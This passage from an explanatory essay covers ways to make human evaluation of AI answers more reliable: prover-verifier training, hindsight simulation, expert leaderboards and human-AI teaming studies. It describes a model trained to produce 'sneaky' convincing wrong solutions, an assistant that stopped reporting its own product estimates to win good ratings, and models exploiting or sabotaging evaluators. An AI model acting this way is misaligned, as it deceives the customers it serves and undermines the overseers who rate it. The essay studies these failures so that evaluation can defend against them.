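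The researchers therefore trained the model against a smaller one, the *verifier*, which predicted whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the model for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions.

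People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. So the training made correct solutions easier to recognise only when the model was in its helpful role, and an evaluator can't tell from a solution which role produced it. The clearer solutions were also somewhat less accurate. The training relied on known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so past the verification limit a company would have to hope that clear writing learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

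Lean takes the same idea to its extreme, because software can check a proof that no human could follow.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims become easy to check later. A customer can't tell from an assistant's description whether a television has 8K resolution, but she finds out when she gets it home. If the assistant falsely says it does, she will give the assistant a good rating in the shop but a bad one a week later.

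Liang, who also led the simulated-shop study, proposed a faster version in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Before rating the advice, evaluators see a simulation of what would probably happen if the customer followed it. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on these ratings served their users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, both in simulations and with people.

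They also argue that this can work even when the AI model simulates the outcome. The trained assistant in the simulated shop had usually kept its own estimates of the products but stopped reporting them. A simulation that draws on those estimates would show the customer at home with the wrong television. If the model wrongly estimates that the television has 8K resolution, though, the simulation will repeat the mistake, and the customer will give it a good rating.

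Simulated hindsight can therefore expose advice that contradicts the model's information, but not errors in that information. Real hindsight can expose both if the evaluator waits long enough. The Air Force Academy's students had not waited long enough when they rated their professors.

Surge AI's leaderboard Antidote uses real outcomes in another way. It asks experts to judge answers to questions they asked weeks ago in their own work, and they often know the outcome by now. Lawyers judge legal reasoning and engineers judge code. Surge says the experts run the code, check the citations, and can spend hours on a single answer. In one of its examples, an answer about dopamine receptors cited real medical papers, but experts who opened them found they had nothing to do with the claims.

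This addresses Surge's complaint about haste on Arena. An engineer who has already fixed a bug can also recognise an answer that names the cause. Knowing the outcome helps less when someone asks for advice. A manager knows how her own decision turned out, but not how a model's different suggestion would have turned out, and she may favour the answer that agrees with what she did.

Surge has a commercial interest here too. It claims that a careful expert can tell which answer will still hold up in a month. Its announcement gives no figures on how often its experts agree with one another or turn out to be right. The claim may be true of citations and code, but experienced professionals often disagreed with one another in GDPval, and AI researchers were poor at predicting which of two methods would work.

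### Sharing the work between people and AI

People and AI models may make different mistakes, in which case a team could outperform either alone. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an AI evaluator judge whatever it was confident about and sent the rest to people.

They tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Evaluators had to mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI evaluator, which could search the web, was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

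The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning, they did better where the verdict was right and worse where it was wrong. The only help that raised overall accuracy was showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its conclusions. With this help, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance.

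This is good evidence that people's judgements tracked hidden quality more closely, because people improved without becoming more inclined to follow the AI's mistakes. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off between AI and people using the same sentences they tested it on. Practice may also have contributed, because some participants had taken part before. In a later round, individual participants' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the quotations made no detectable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

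Two follow-up studies on more varied tasks found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and a model on questions about science, long texts and deception. Combining their answers according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. On questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People mostly adopted good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, while the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong could have been chance.

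Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. They think the smaller questions were about what a conversation covered rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive.

In the largest study so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

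When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. Their accuracy rose 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. Their answers had become more like Sonnet's, which made them less useful for correcting it. On plans that were dangerous, their accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2%. When a correct answer was among the three but was not Sonnet's first choice, people seldom picked it. On one set of questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see how Sonnet had ranked the answers.

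The comparison between aided and unaided people is observational, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. On some factual questions, the assistant also couldn't search the web, while the version of Sonnet that set the benchmark could. This may help explain why aided people did 26.3 points worse on one of the factual sets. A second kind of help, which used Gemini to split up the task, led to a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, on items that Gemini got wrong.

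Shi and colleagues also tried 260 rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's. Even with the best-performing rule for each, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. Choosing well requires knowing when the AI is wrong, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to that.

### Why people might stay involved

Jain and colleagues give several reasons for companies to keep paying human evaluators even if AI evaluators keep improving. A model in training can learn to exploit an AI evaluator's weaknesses, and a team of humans and AIs is harder to exploit if the two have different weaknesses. Shi's data offer some support for this, since a person and a model made less similar mistakes than two models did. An advanced AI evaluator might also deliberately sabotage the process, and society has much more experience deciding which people to trust than which AIs to trust.

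Jain and colleagues also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want, because human preferences are what the AI is trying to get right. They add that values change and new situations arise that nobody has expressed a view on, so an AI model would have to keep consulting people to know what they want.

Even if a very capable model could predict what a panel of people would say, someone would still have to convene the panel occasionally to check the predictions. A more practical objection to consulting people is that their statements about what they want are unreliable, as Wu's swapped answers showed. People may be the only source of information about their values, but asking them to read quickly and click once is a poor way to learn what those values are.

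This argument also covers only part of what evaluators do, because it doesn't give people the last word on matters of fact.

### What somebody still has to check

All of these methods depend on evaluators being able to check some part of the answer, such as a quotation, a line of code, a disease in their own field, or a television that has been delivered. When the methods worked, they gave evaluators something they could check or made it easier to find. When people got only the model's opinion and its reasons, they mostly became more likely to agree with the model.

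Researchers face the same limit when they test the methods. They knew the right answers, so they could measure whether people had become more accurate or only more trusting. Jain and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI improves, because supplying those answers will require increasingly skilled experts.

The 40-year-old choosing a pension plan could use most of this help. A critic could point out that one plan's projection leaves out its fees, and she could confirm this with the brochure and a calculator. A tax lawyer could rule out a plan that breaks the contribution rules. A simulation could show her a thousand possible retirements, but she could not judge the share-price assumptions behind them. Two models could debate whether shares will beat bonds over the next thirty years, and both could quote genuine figures from the last thirty. If she then prefers the plan with more shares,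 the company learns something about how much risk she is willing to take but nothing about how shares will perform.
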